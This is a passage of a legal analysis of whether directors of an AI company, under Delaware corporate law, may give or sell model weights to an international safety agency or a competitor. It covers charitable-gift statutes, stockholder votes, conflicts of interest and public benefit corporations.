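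Directors may care about humanity. The judges in *Dodge* were sure that philanthropic feelings had strongly influenced Ford's plans, but they let the expansion go ahead because they were not convinced that it threatened the stockholders. They ruled out running a company primarily to benefit others, with only incidental benefit to its stockholders. A director may therefore be glad that a transfer makes the world safer, as long as she also honestly believes that it is good for the company.

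Because so much depends on the explanation directors give, the rule to some extent just encourages them to hire better lawyers. If they are sued, though, a court may reject a false reason.

Ford may have made a mistake by not telling the court his commercial reasons for his policy. Roe (2021) argues in *Dodge v. Ford* that Ford had good ones. His company had a very profitable monopoly, and it needed cash for the new factory and contented workers who would not join a union. But he could not say in court that he was protecting monopoly profits without offending both his workers and his customers. AI companies face a milder version of this problem, because talk of benefiting humanity may help them recruit staff and reassure governments.

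### A catastrophe that would also destroy the company

A company would most naturally share a dangerous technology to prevent a disaster. A disaster that killed millions of people or wrecked the economy would presumably ruin the company too, so its directors could say they were protecting its long-term value.

Delaware law seems to allow this argument, although no Delaware court appears to have ruled on it. Laster rejected McRitchie's claim that the existing rule forces directors to ignore the harm their company does to the economy. He said directors "can and should" consider such effects, because a company that becomes a pariah by profoundly harming society will not keep its value for long. If directors may consider that risk, they may surely consider the risk that the company will cease to exist, even if acting on it would also benefit everyone else.

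A financial justification can count only the company's own loss from a disaster. Suppose the company will be worth $1 trillion if no disaster happens and nothing if one does, and the chance of a disaster is 20%. Its expected value is then $800 billion. A transfer that costs $100 billion and cuts the chance to 10% raises the expected value to 90% of $900 billion, or $810 billion, so the directors could defend it on financial grounds alone.

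If the same transfer only cuts the chance from 20% to 19%, the expected value falls to 81% of $900 billion, or $729 billion. A one-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe would be worth far more than $100 billion to humanity, but it adds only about $10 billion of expected value for a company worth $1 trillion. The calculation would also exclude the stockholders' own interest in staying alive. Delaware courts have held that directors owe nothing extra to stockholders who are also employees, because the duty covers them only as owners of shares, and the same reasoning would apply to their survival.

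No court would demand this arithmetic from a disinterested board. Under the business judgment rule, directors must honestly and rationally believe the transfer is worth its cost to the company, and nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to prove them wrong. But the figures affect the directors' credibility. A director who thinks the transfer will reduce the risk by one percentage point, and knows it will cost a tenth of the company's value, can hardly claim to be acting for the stockholders.

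The directors would also have to explain how the transfer reduces the danger. The craigslist directors failed on a similar point. They said they feared what would happen to the site after their deaths, but the rights plan restricted eBay's sale of its shares, which had no effect on when the site's culture might change. Handing over model weights could increase the danger by creating another copy that someone might steal. A board that had not considered this would struggle to show that safety was its real reason.

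The argument is fairly strong in version B. If the rivals' commitments slow a dangerous race, they reduce the risk from every company that signs, and a reduction of several points is at least plausible. The company would also save money on computing. Its directors could tell the public that the deal makes the world safer and tell stockholders that it makes the company more valuable, and both could be true.

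In version C the rivals promise nothing and can go on racing, so any reduction in risk has to come from what the agency does with the model, such as finding flaws that all developers could then fix. That might justify offering the agency free access through an API, or giving away an older model if the cost is a few billion dollars. It would be much harder to justify giving away the weights and training methods of a model that supports half of the company's value. Even if the company's chance of ruin were as high as two in three, the directors would have to believe that one agency's research could roughly halve it. Otherwise they would be making the gift for the world's sake, which is not a sufficient reason in an ordinary corporation, and they would also face a claim of waste.

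## Gifts to charities, governments and international bodies

Delaware law lets a company make charitable gifts even though it otherwise treats giving away the company's property as waste. Section 122 of the DGCL gives every Delaware corporation the power to make donations, in section 122(9), and to do business that helps a government, in section 122(12). If either power freed directors from putting stockholders first, a board could give a model to an international agency and say openly that it did so for humanity's sake.

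### The power to donate

Statutes on corporate giving exist because courts once doubted that companies could give at all. Until the 1950s, directors generally could not spend a company's money on good causes unless the spending served the company's own purposes. Every state now has a statute that permits donations, according to *The Rights of Shareholders in Authorizing Corporate Philanthropy* (Pearce, 2015).

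As of July 2026, the Delaware Code permits donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes" and in aid of a war or other national emergency. It sets no maximum, and it restricts the purpose of a gift but not the recipient. A foreign government or a treaty body could therefore receive a donation if the purpose was public welfare or science, and an agency that studied dangerous AI models would easily qualify.

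The words about emergencies probably add little, because a gift that helps in a national emergency would normally serve the public welfare anyway. The United States usually has dozens of declared national emergencies in force, most of them supporting sanctions, so a board could almost always cite one, but a court would presumably ask how the gift helped with that emergency.

Seven states, including California and New York, let companies make gifts whether or not the company benefits. Delaware's statute has no such wording, as *Professor Bainbridge Precises Corporate Philanthropy* (2017) notes when comparing it with California's. A Delaware judge could infer that a gift must bring the company some benefit.

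Yosifon (2013), in *Corporate Aid of Governmental Authority*, reaches that conclusion by separating what a company has the power to do from whom it must benefit. A railway company has the power to sign contracts, for example, but its directors must sign them for the stockholders' benefit. He applies the same reasoning to gifts. If a board makes a modest donation that it sincerely believes will harm the stockholders in both the short and the long run, Yosifon thinks a Delaware court would block the gift and might hold the directors liable for acting in bad faith.

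### Business in aid of a government

Section 122(12) looks more promising for a board that wants to help an international authority. It lets a company transact any lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority". Yosifon found no reported case applying or interpreting it as of 2013, so its meaning depends on its wording and a limited history.

The original version, from 1967, applied only in a war or other national emergency and only when a government asked for help. Delaware dropped both conditions in 1969. The change followed a similar one in the Model Business Corporation Act, a template the American Bar Association drafts for states to copy. The notes to that template mentioned government efforts against poverty, disease and civil strife, and George Gibson, who worked on it, said the committee meant "to embrace the widest possible public good".

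This history gives some support to reading section 122(12) as permission to put the public first. Robert Rhee, writing in 2010 with the 2008 financial crisis in mind, relied partly on this provision to argue that directors should be exempt from their fiduciary duties in cases of public necessity. Yosifon calls the argument thoughtful but flawed. He would prefer the law to make directors attend to everyone a company affects, but he doubts that Delaware courts would read such a large exception into a power they have never discussed. Samuel Arsht, a Delaware lawyer who helped draft the 1967 statute, wrote that nobody would seriously doubt that companies already had the new powers, and that listing them might make the statute look modern. His account suggests that he did not see the list as a major change in directors' duties.

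The phrase "transact business" also fits a gift poorly, because it suggests dealing with someone and section 122(9) already covers donations. It better fits DuPont's wartime work on the atomic bomb project, for which the company took its costs and a fee of one dollar. An AI company that ran its model for a government at cost would be doing something similar.

The provision does not name a country, so it may cover aid to a foreign government. The template once referred to aid for the United States, but its drafters removed those words in 1969. Yosifon asks whether an international body such as the International Criminal Court would count, but does not answer. An agency created by a treaty that the United States had joined would have a good claim to be a governmental authority. The claim would be much weaker for an agency that the US government opposed, and export controls might make a transfer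 to it unlawful in any case.

A competitor is not a governmental authority, but giving technology to a competitor could still aid a government, for instance if the Defense Department asked a company to share its model with a rival building a military system. Without such a request, the board would have to explain how helping the rival helped any government.

### From a $1,500 gift to an art museum

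The best-known case on corporate giving began in July 1951, when the A.P. Smith Manufacturing Company, a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants, decided to give Princeton University $1,500. Some stockholders questioned the gift, and the company asked a court to declare it lawful. Open Casebook's *The Role of Corporations in Society* (2024) reprints the opinion. The company's president testified that the gift was a sound investment because it would bring goodwill and because industry needed educated staff. A former chairman of US Steel added that capitalism owed its survival in part to private universities.

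The objectors did not dispute any of this, but argued that the company had no power to make gifts, since its charter did not mention them and New Jersey had passed its statutes on giving long after the company was formed in 1896. In 1953 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled for the company, holding that the statutes applied and that companies could make reasonable gifts even without them. The judges noted that the gift was modest, that Princeton was a leading university and that nobody had suggested it was a "pet charity" of the directors.

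The judges also treated the gift as a matter of the "survival of the corporation in a free enterprise system". An AI company's board could borrow that reasoning, because its gift would also be meant to preserve the society its business depends on. But the judges accepted a distant and speculative benefit for a gift of $1,500, and they would surely have wanted better evidence for one worth a tenth of the company's value.

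In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), Delaware's Court of Chancery relied on the New Jersey decision. Girard Henderson controlled Alexander Dawson, Inc. His former wife had formed Theodora Holding, which, as Vice Chancellor Marvel recorded, held 11,000 of the company's 40,500 common shares. In April 1967 Henderson asked the board to give company stock worth $528,000 to a charitable foundation he controlled. The gift was for a camp for underprivileged boys, according to Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*.

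Marvel upheld the gift. He held that a donation must be reasonable and found the tax code's limit on deductions for corporate gifts a "helpful guide", according to Lexplug's summary, *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*. The limit was then 5% of income, so the company could have deducted about $957,000 from its income of $19.1 million that year. The gift was only 2.8% of income. After tax savings, each dollar given cost the stockholders 15 cents.

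*Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991) involved a larger sum and a more obvious personal interest. Armand Hammer, the chairman and chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, was over 90 and had promised for years to leave his art collection to the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. When talks with the museum broke down, he proposed that Occidental build him his own museum. The company would spend about $50 million on construction and $35.6 million on an annuity to fund the new museum's early years, and would give it a 30-year rent-free lease. Construction and the annuity alone came to about 30 cents for each of Occidental's 290 million shares. The public would get a collection worth $300 million to $400 million, and Occidental would get recognition and seats on the museum's board.

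Occidental's board prepared much more carefully than Trans Union's had. It hired outside lawyers and accountants, and one law firm gave each director a 96-page memorandum on the size of the gift, its effect on the company's finances and how it compared with other companies' donations. Eight independent directors then approved the plan, subject to conditions.

Stockholders sued anyway, and one group agreed to settle. The settlement put Occidental's name on the building, limited construction spending, and capped future gifts to charities linked to Hammer at roughly three cents a share each year. Other stockholders objected, including California's public pension fund. The Court of Chancery called the benefit of the settlement "meager" but approved it because the claims were likely to fail. The Supreme Court of Delaware upheld the approval, agreeing that the business judgment rule would probably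 protect the independent directors and that the gift was reasonable given Occidental's net worth, pre-tax income and tax savings.

The case is a weaker precedent than it looks because no court ever tried the claim that the museum was a waste of money. Holland (1991) explained in *Kahn v. Sullivan* that the appeal concerned the approval of a settlement, so the judges estimated the objectors' chances of winning.

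### What counts as a reasonable gift

Yosifon finds two requirements in the Delaware cases: a gift must be reasonable in size and reasonably connected to the stockholders' interests. He thinks this is stricter than the business judgment rule, because a court looks at the gift itself as well as how the board chose it. Pearce reads *Theodora* as extending the business judgment rule to gifts. *Kahn* suggests that both are partly right, because the court expected the rule to protect the directors' decision but still checked the size of the gift when it considered the claim of waste. An independent and well-prepared board could therefore lose if it gave too much.

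The tax limit is only a guide to whether a gift is too large. A company may lawfully give more than it can deduct, and section 122(9) does not mention tax. In *Kahn* the court also considered the company's net worth. At the time of the Princeton gift, New Jersey's statute set a firmer limit by requiring stockholder approval for gifts above 1% of a company's capital and surplus (roughly, the stockholders' stake as the accounts record it). Delaware has no equivalent. A gift below the tax limit can still be unlawful, for example if the directors were enriching themselves through a friendly charity.

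Still, the guide would matter in a dispute over the gift of a model. A judge deciding whether a gift is too large will want a number, and Delaware courts have used this one. A board that gave many times the limit would have to explain why the court should ignore the limit.

### The yardstick applied to a leading model

Congress raised the limit on corporate deductions for charitable gifts to 10% of taxable income in 1981. From the 2026 tax year, companies also cannot deduct the part of their giving that falls below 1% of taxable income. The 10% ceiling is the useful figure for a court deciding whether a gift is excessive, because the new floor has no bearing on that question.

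Suppose a company has taxable income of $30 billion, all of it from a model that nobody else can offer. The ceiling is $3 billion. If the company gave that much in cash to a US charity, it could deduct $2.7 billion. At the federal tax rate of 21%, the deduction would save $567 million, and the stockholders would bear the remaining $2.4 billion or so. That is about 81 cents per dollar given, compared with 15 cents in *Theodora*.

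The table compares the ceiling with some possible losses from sharing technology. The losses are assumptions, chosen to show the range.

| What the company gives up | Loss to stockholders | Loss divided by the $3 billion ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year of free API access for an agency's researchers | $0.2 billion | 0.07 |
| The weights of a model it is about to replace | $2 billion | 0.7 |
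| One year of exclusivity in its leading model, if a competitor gets a copy | $20 billion | 6.7 |
| A tenth of the value of a $1 trillion company | $100 billion | 33 |
| Half the value of a $1 trillion company | $500 billion | 167 |

The first two gifts fit within the ceiling, and the others far exceed it. A $100 billion loss would fall within 10% of income only if the company had taxable income of $1 trillion in a single year, far more than any company has ever earned. A company with $150 billion of taxable income from advertising and cloud computing would have a ceiling of $15 billion. It could stay within that ceiling if it gave away a model that mattered little to its sales, but probably not if it gave away one that supported them.

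Measuring gifts against 10% of taxable income works badly for a developer that spends everything it earns on chips and research. Such a company may have no taxable income, so even a laptop given to a school would exceed the 10%. A court would be very unlikely to rule out such a small gift, so it would have to look at net worth or some other measure of what the company could afford.

The gift is even harder to value. Training the model may have cost billions of dollars, but losing exclusivity may cost the company far more. Nobody can observe that loss because it depends on how long the model would have stayed ahead of competitors, so two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

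For software and know-how that a company developed itself, tax law generally limits the deduction for a gift to costs the company has not already written off, which may be close to zero. It generally allows no deduction when the donor gives only a right to use something and keeps the rest, as a company would if it kept its own copy of the weights. A direct gift to an international agency usually does not qualify either, because the recipient must normally be a US charity or government body. In version C the company would therefore probably save no tax. The board could not use the low tax value as proof that the gift was small, because a court would look at what the stockholders had lost.

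Cash gifts are much easier to measure against a company's income than gifts of technology. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise part of any extraordinary profits to the public, payments would rise and fall with income.

### Executives who give for their own reputation

Critics of corporate giving say that executives use other people's money to buy themselves admiration. Pearce describes how news coverage of a company's donations makes its leaders better known and helps them win seats on other boards. Hammer's museum seems a clear example, because he had his company build it after another museum rejected his terms, and it carried his name. When Pearce wrote in 2015, US securities rules did not require companies to disclose their charitable gifts. A 1997 bill to change this, H.R. 944, never became law.

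An AI executive who gave a famous model to the world could gain far more prestige than Hammer did. The executive might be remembered as the person who made AI safe, while the stockholders would bear nearly all of the cost. A court should therefore be suspicious of a founder who pushes such a gift through a compliant board.

Defenders reply that a gift can improve an executive's reputation and still be good for the company. Occidental had supported exhibitions of Hammer's collection in at least 18 foreign countries, and it had operations or was negotiating contracts in most of them. Courts also do not assume that ties to a charity corrupt a director. In 2011 stockholders of Goldman Sachs complained that the bank's foundation had given to charities linked to its directors, including at least $200,000 to the University of Chicago, where one director was a trustee. The Court of Chancery rejected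 the claims because nothing showed that the money had influenced the directors' decisions.

The reply is convincing for ordinary donations, where the sums are small and the business benefit is at least plausible, but much less so for a gift worth a tenth of the company. Approval by independent directors would help, as it did in *Kahn*, but the directors would need to ask whether the company would make the same gift if nobody learned who had proposed it.

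### The example offer as a donation

Section 122(9) plainly covers the purpose of Version C, the free transfer to an international agency. The directors could say that they were supporting science and public welfare, and the lack of payment would not by itself make the transfer waste, because a donation never brings payment. They would be in a better position than if they had given the files away without relying on the statute.

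The size of the gift is the problem. If the model supports half of a $1 trillion valuation, the possible loss is more than a hundred times the tax ceiling in the example, and no Delaware decision has approved a gift anywhere near that size. Directors who relied on the statute would also still have to connect the gift to the stockholders' interests by explaining how the company gains enough to justify the cost.

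Free API access or an older model would be much easier to defend as a donation, because the company could keep its loss within the ceiling. The company could also ask for something in return, as Occidental did, such as a seat on the agency's technical committee or early notice of any flaws the agency's researchers found. Early notice might well be worth more to an AI company than public recognition on a museum plaque.

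Version D, the free transfer to a competitor, fits section 122(9) badly. A competitor is not a charity, and most of the benefit would go to its own stockholders. The directors might argue that the public would be safer if a careless rival used their better-behaved model, which is at least a public purpose. But the rival could remove the safeguards, and nothing would oblige it to use the model for the public's benefit. The tax yardstick would not help, because a gift to a commercial competitor is not a charitable contribution, whatever its size.

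If the directors want to make the rival's models safer, they could publish their safety research for everyone to use. That would look much more like a scientific donation, and the company would keep its weights.

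## Transfers of the whole business and conflicts of interest

A board can sell or donate a single asset without asking the stockholders, but it needs their vote to dispose of substantially the whole business. Directors who sell control of the company must look for the best price, and directors with a personal interest in a deal may have to prove in court that it was fair.

### When the stockholders must vote

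Under section 271 of the DGCL, a corporation may "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of its assets only if the board approves the terms and the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares vote in favour. Unvoted shares therefore count against the deal. If the holders of 70% of the shares vote, more than 71% of the votes cast must be in favour.

The statute does not define "substantially all." Delaware courts use a test from *Gimbel v. Signal Companies* (1974), weighing both the size of the assets and their role in the business. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) quotes it, the test requires a vote if the assets are "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose.

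Signal had begun as an oil company and grown into a conglomerate that also made trucks and aerospace equipment. Its board agreed to sell the oil business for $480 million without a stockholder vote. That business accounted for 41% of Signal's net worth, but only 26% of its assets and 15% of its revenue. The Court of Chancery held that no vote was necessary, because Signal often bought and sold businesses and oil was no longer central to it. But the judge granted a temporary order against the sale because the price might have been far too low.

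In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), the same court required a vote on the sale of a subsidiary that held 51% of a company's assets and made about 45% of its sales. The company had always made steel drums and planned to switch to plastic ones, which the judge considered a radical change. Lawyers worried afterwards that a sale of about half a company might need a vote.

Leo Strine, then a judge on the court, took a much narrower view of section 271 in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International* (2004). Hollinger International was selling London's *Daily Telegraph* and keeping the *Chicago Sun-Times*. Its controlling stockholder, a company run by the press magnate Conrad Black, demanded a stockholder vote. The Telegraph business was about 57% of the company's value and about half of its revenue, but Strine held that no vote was necessary. He read "substantially all" to mean "essentially everything",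 and the company would still own the Chicago papers, a substantial and profitable business. He gave no weight to the *Telegraph*'s prestige, because the test concerns an asset's economic importance.

Based on *Hollinger*, a company probably would not need a shareholder vote to sell a model that accounts for half of its value, since it would keep its staff, its chips and the model it is training next. A developer with only one product is more likely to need a vote, especially if it also sells its training methods and lends its engineers.

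### Whether a copy counts as a sale

No Delaware decision appears to settle whether a non-exclusive licence can ever require a vote under section 271. The closest term in the section is "lease", but an owner who leases out a building normally cannot use it during the lease, whereas a company that grants a non-exclusive licence to a copy of its weights can go on using the model and license it to others. An exclusive, permanent licence leaves the company with little more than formal ownership, so a court might well treat it as a sale.

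Giving away a copy fits the statute even less well, because a company that receives nothing in return has not sold or exchanged anything, and an open release has no buyer. Stockholders may therefore have a weaker claim to a vote on a gift than on a sale, although they lose more from a gift. Their main protection is the separate rule that only a unanimous vote can validate a gift.

A stockholder could reply that the company gave up its exclusivity, which was nearly all it had. Some AI deals come close to those facts. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection AI about $650 million, hired almost all of its roughly 70 employees and took a licence to its technology. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* that many licences in such deals are non-exclusive, but that a licence is worth much less to anyone else once the founding engineers have left. Fridman (2026) considers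 the competitive effect of the Inflection deal nearly identical to that of an ordinary acquisition.

Both were writing about antitrust, where regulators can look past a deal's legal form. Delaware courts are less willing to. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), a company sold all its assets for the buyer's shares and then dissolved, which had the same result as a merger. A stockholder wanted the extra rights a merger would have given him, but the Supreme Court of Delaware held that the company could choose the form it preferred. By the same reasoning, a board that licenses a model without selling it could probably avoid a stockholder vote.

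These deals have not tested the point. Inflection's investors gave up their right to sue as part of the deal. Hutchinson argues that the licence fee in such deals is largely a way to buy off claims that the directors breached their duties. A company that gives its model away receives no licence fee, so it has none to offer its stockholders in exchange for dropping such claims.

A charter can require more than the statute does. Stream TV, a struggling developer of 3D screens, agreed to transfer its assets to a company owned by its secured creditors. Its charter required a vote of one class of stock on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all of its "assets or intellectual property". The Delaware Supreme Court (2022) held that the transfer needed that vote. Wording this broad could cover a gift of model weights, so a board should read its charter before relying on section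 271.

### Selling control of the company

The duty to seek the best price comes from a 1986 decision of the Supreme Court of Delaware about the sale of Revlon. In 1985 Revlon's directors were resisting a bid from the investor Ronald Perelman and agreed to sell to a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little. To discourage Perelman, they gave Forstmann an option to buy two divisions cheaply. The court held that once the directors had decided to sell the company, they had become "auctioneers" and had to get the best price for the stockholders.

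*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) separates two effects of the doctrine. First, directors must seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders, though this duty does not apply to PBCs. Second, a court will generally review whether the directors ran the sale reasonably, which is a stricter test than the business judgment rule.

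A sale of control triggers the board's duty to seek the best price. If no one controls a company, a buyer who wants control usually has to pay the stockholders extra for it, and they can collect that premium only once. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), Paramount's stockholders would have received cash and shares in a merged company controlled by Sumner Redstone, so the Supreme Court of Delaware required Paramount's board to seek the best price. A merger paid for entirely in shares does not normally trigger the duty if the merged company has no controlling stockholder, because the stockholders can still receive a premium later.

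The duty would apply if an AI company merged with Meta, because its stockholders would end up in a company that Mark Zuckerberg controls. It would also apply if an international project bought the company for cash or acquired most of its votes, even if the parties called the deal a safety partnership. Sharing a copy of a model normally would not trigger the duty, because the stockholders would keep their shares and control would not change hands.

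In a sale of control, directors of an ordinary corporation cannot accept less money because they think one buyer is safer, but they can consider how likely each buyer is to complete the deal. Suppose a rival offers $1.2 trillion, but there is a 50% chance that regulators will block the purchase. If the company would be worth $800 billion after a blocked deal, the offer has an expected value of $1 trillion. An international project that offered $1.1 trillion and was certain to complete would be the better buyer on financial grounds alone, and the directors could welcome the extra safety as well.

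### Directors and founders with something to gain

The business judgment rule does not protect a transfer if most of the directors who approved it had a conflict, or if a controlling stockholder is on both sides of the deal. The court then reviews the deal for entire fairness, unless the board followed a procedure that cures the conflict. Greco's *A Corporate Governance Solution to the Inefficiencies of Entire Fairness* calls entire fairness the most onerous standard of review.

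Signal, the conglomerate in *Gimbel*, was also a defendant in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the case that defined entire fairness. After selling its oil business, Signal bought 50.5% of UOP, an industrial company, and in 1978 it bought out the other stockholders at $21 a share. Two Signal executives who also sat on UOP's board had used UOP's information to write a report for Signal, in which they concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. They never showed the report to UOP's other directors, who had four business days to consider the offer.

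The Supreme Court of Delaware ruled that the deal was unfair. It divided fairness into fair price and fair dealing, which covers a deal's timing, negotiation and disclosure, but said judges must weigh the two together. It also held that someone who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to both companies.

An AI company's directors could face a similar problem if one of them is a partner in a venture fund that owns part of the recipient. Suppose a free model is worth $20 billion to a competitor and a director owns 1% of that competitor. The director would gain about $200 million, which would be material to almost anyone. An ordinary index fund holding is unlikely to matter.

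Founders may want a reward that is harder to measure, such as a place in history or a seat on the agency's governing body. Judge William Allen wrote in a 1989 case about RJR Nabisco that emotions other than greed can lead a director astray, including envy, revenge, shame and pride. In practice, a court will usually want more than evidence that a founder enjoys being admired, and a promised job at the agency would be much easier to prove.

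A founder who owns a large stake also has a reason not to give too much away. If a transfer costs the company $100 billion, a founder with 15% of the shares loses $15 billion. That loss makes vanity a less likely explanation for the gift, but the gift could still be bad for the other stockholders.

### The safe harbors of section 144

Section 144 of the DGCL sets out procedures that protect a deal despite a conflict. Delaware rewrote it in March 2025, after Tesla, Dropbox and other founder-led companies moved to other states. Open Casebook reports that supporters of the change hoped to discourage more companies from leaving.

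When a director or officer has the conflict, the deal is protected if the directors without a conflict know the material facts and a majority of them approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. The deal is also protected if the disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote. A court cannot award damages over a protected deal or grant equitable relief, such as an order stopping it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144* (2026).

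The new statute changed the rules most for controlling stockholders. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court had ruled that courts would review a deal giving a controlling stockholder a special benefit leniently only if an independent committee and the disinterested stockholders had both approved it. Under the statute, either approval is enough, unless the controlling stockholder is taking the company private.

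The Supreme Court of Delaware upheld the statute in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on February 27, 2026, rejecting opponents' argument that the legislature had unlawfully taken away the Court of Chancery's power to grant equitable relief. Burke (2026) cites the case in *Startup Founder Disputes Increasingly Turn On Governance* as one of several decisions that bear on tensions over founders' control.

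The safe harbor does not protect a careless board. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, the chief executive of the food company Whole Earth Brands was the son of a man whose company was trying to buy it. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) describes how he leaked confidential information to his father's company. After he resigned as chief executive, he regained access to confidential information because he stayed on the board, and he kept leaking it. The stockholders received a document that wrongly said he had played no part in the process. The court refused to apply the safe harbor at that early stage of the case. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* notes that exculpation still protected the five outside directors, leaving claims against only the chief executive and the executive chairman.

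A stockholder must allege bad faith when the safe harbor for directors' conflicts and an exculpation clause both apply, according to *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The definition of good faith is therefore important, and judges are now arguing about it in a case against another founder-led company.

### The Cloudflare ruling

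Cloudflare runs a network that speeds up and protects websites. In 2026 its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, sought a new share structure that would let them keep control while selling their stakes down to as little as 2%, according to the lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare's Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). The company called the plan a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged. A special committee of independent directors approved it.

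In October 2026 Travis Laster, the judge who decided *McRitchie*, blocked the plan in a preliminary ruling. He found that the stockholders had a reasonable chance of proving that the committee had acted to appease the founders instead of advancing the company's interests, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*.

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, strongly criticize the decision. They point out that Laster found the committee members independent and not negligent, and wrote that the committee's process had "all the outward signs of diligent and careful effort". They say his evidence of bad faith included the board's use of the messaging app Signal and Prince's temper. They argue that bad faith requires knowing wrongdoing, and that the legislature meant the new section 144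 to make courts more deferential.

The Disney case's definition of bad faith would cover a committee that knowingly put the founders' wishes ahead of the company's good. The critics argue more convincingly that a bad-tempered chief executive and a private messaging app would be weak proof of what several independent directors intended. But Laster also compared the committee to the one in a 2011 case about the mining company Southern Peru. That committee had looked for ways to justify the controlling stockholder's price instead of bargaining for a better one. The controlling stockholder had to pay about $2 billion, including interest.

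Laster quickly allowed an appeal. Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) reported on November 19 that Cloudflare had asked the Supreme Court of Delaware to revive the plan and that the court was hearing the appeal on an expedited schedule. The Court of Chancery has also set a January hearing in a similar dispute over Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

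If the decision stands, a founder who wants to give a model away cannot rely on independent directors who merely follow the right steps. The directors would need their own advisers, enough time and a real willingness to refuse, and their messages to one another should show that they debated what the company would gain. A committee that behaves this way will be easier to defend even if Cloudflare wins.

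A share structure like Cloudflare's would also weaken a founder's financial reason not to give the technology away. A founder who has sold down from 15% to 2% of the company would bear only $2 billion of a $100 billion loss, but would still have the votes to replace directors who opposed the gift.

### The example offer under these rules

In version A, the company sells a copy to the agency and keeps its own, so it probably needs no stockholder vote and has no duty to seek the best price. If the agency also asked it to delete its copy and hand over its data centres and staff, the deal would look like a sale of substantially all its assets. The stockholders would then have to vote, and if the agency paid in cash, the directors would probably have to seek the best price. If a director expected a senior post at the agency, the other directors should make the decision.

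Version B is more likely to involve conflicts, because several rivals benefit from the agreement and the company's directors may have ties to one of them. Directors without such ties could approve the agreement under section 144. They would have to understand what each rival was promising, and they should not let a colleague with a stake in a rival negotiate the terms. If most of the board had conflicts and no safe harbor applied, the directors would have to prove that the rivals' promises were worth what the company gave up, which would be difficult without a market price.

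In version C, section 271 probably does not apply, and the founder's influence is likely to be the hardest question. Suppose the founder controls the votes, has publicly promised the model to the agency, and then asks a committee to approve the gift. The committee would feel pressure not to embarrass the founder, and a stockholder would cite *Cloudflare*. A vote of the disinterested stockholders would help with the conflict, but a majority still could not validate a gift.

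A conflict would be most damaging in version D. If the directors who approved the transfer owned shares in the competitor and no safe harbor applied, they would have to prove that a price of zero was fair. Approval by disinterested directors would remove that burden, though the board would still need a good reason for giving a competitor something so valuable.

If an AI company merged with a competitor, its stockholders would normally get a vote and might also be entitled to the best available price. They would probably get neither if the company gave the competitor its model for nothing, and would have to rely on the rules against waste and bad faith.

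## The balancing duty of public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation can say that they are giving technology away to benefit the public, because serving the public is part of the company's legal purpose. In an ordinary corporation, the same statement could be evidence of bad faith. A few short sections of the Delaware General Corporation Law determine how far this freedom extends. A Delaware court first applied those sections to directors' duties in July 2026.

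### What the charter must name

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is meant to operate responsibly and sustainably, and its charter must name at least one specific public benefit as part of the company's business or purpose. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the company's stockholders. The statute's examples include scientific and technological effects, so making AI safer would qualify.

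A PBC's founders can define its public benefit narrowly or broadly in the charter. A promise to give safety researchers access to the company's models would directly support a transfer to an agency that studies dangerous AI, while a promise to advance technology could support almost any decision, including a refusal to share. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon found that most PBCs' statements of purpose are too vague to have legal significance or reliably constrain directors.

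An ordinary corporation can also become a PBC. Delaware originally required the holders of 90% of the stock to agree, but a majority of the outstanding shares is now enough. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) dates the end of the special supermajority rule to 2020. A majority of stockholders cannot validate a gift, but they could vote to convert the company before it gave its model away, which would change the purpose against which a court would judge the gift.

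Directors who propose converting a company to a public benefit corporation still owe the duties of an ordinary board, so they need a reason to think the conversion will help stockholders. *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* (Yosifon, 2025) discusses two. A company that credibly commits to a wider purpose may spend less to attract staff and customers, and directors who worry less about lawsuits may run it more profitably. Neither reason would be convincing if the board planned to give away half of the company's value soon after converting.

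### The three interests

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. It does not rank them or provide a formula. Yosifon argues that directors have to judge how much each interest matters rather than give each an equal share, and he describes this as doing ethics, not math. Unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, who choose how to pursue a fixed goal, PBC directors have some choice about the goal itself.

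The balancing duty could change the outcome for a transfer that makes a disaster slightly less likely. In the earlier example, a transfer that cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 19% lowered a $1 trillion company's expected value by $71 billion. But if the disaster would kill 100 million people, the transfer would prevent a million expected deaths at a cost of about $71,000 each. US regulators routinely value a life at more than $10 million. A PBC's directors could approve the transfer while admitting that it would lose the stockholders money.

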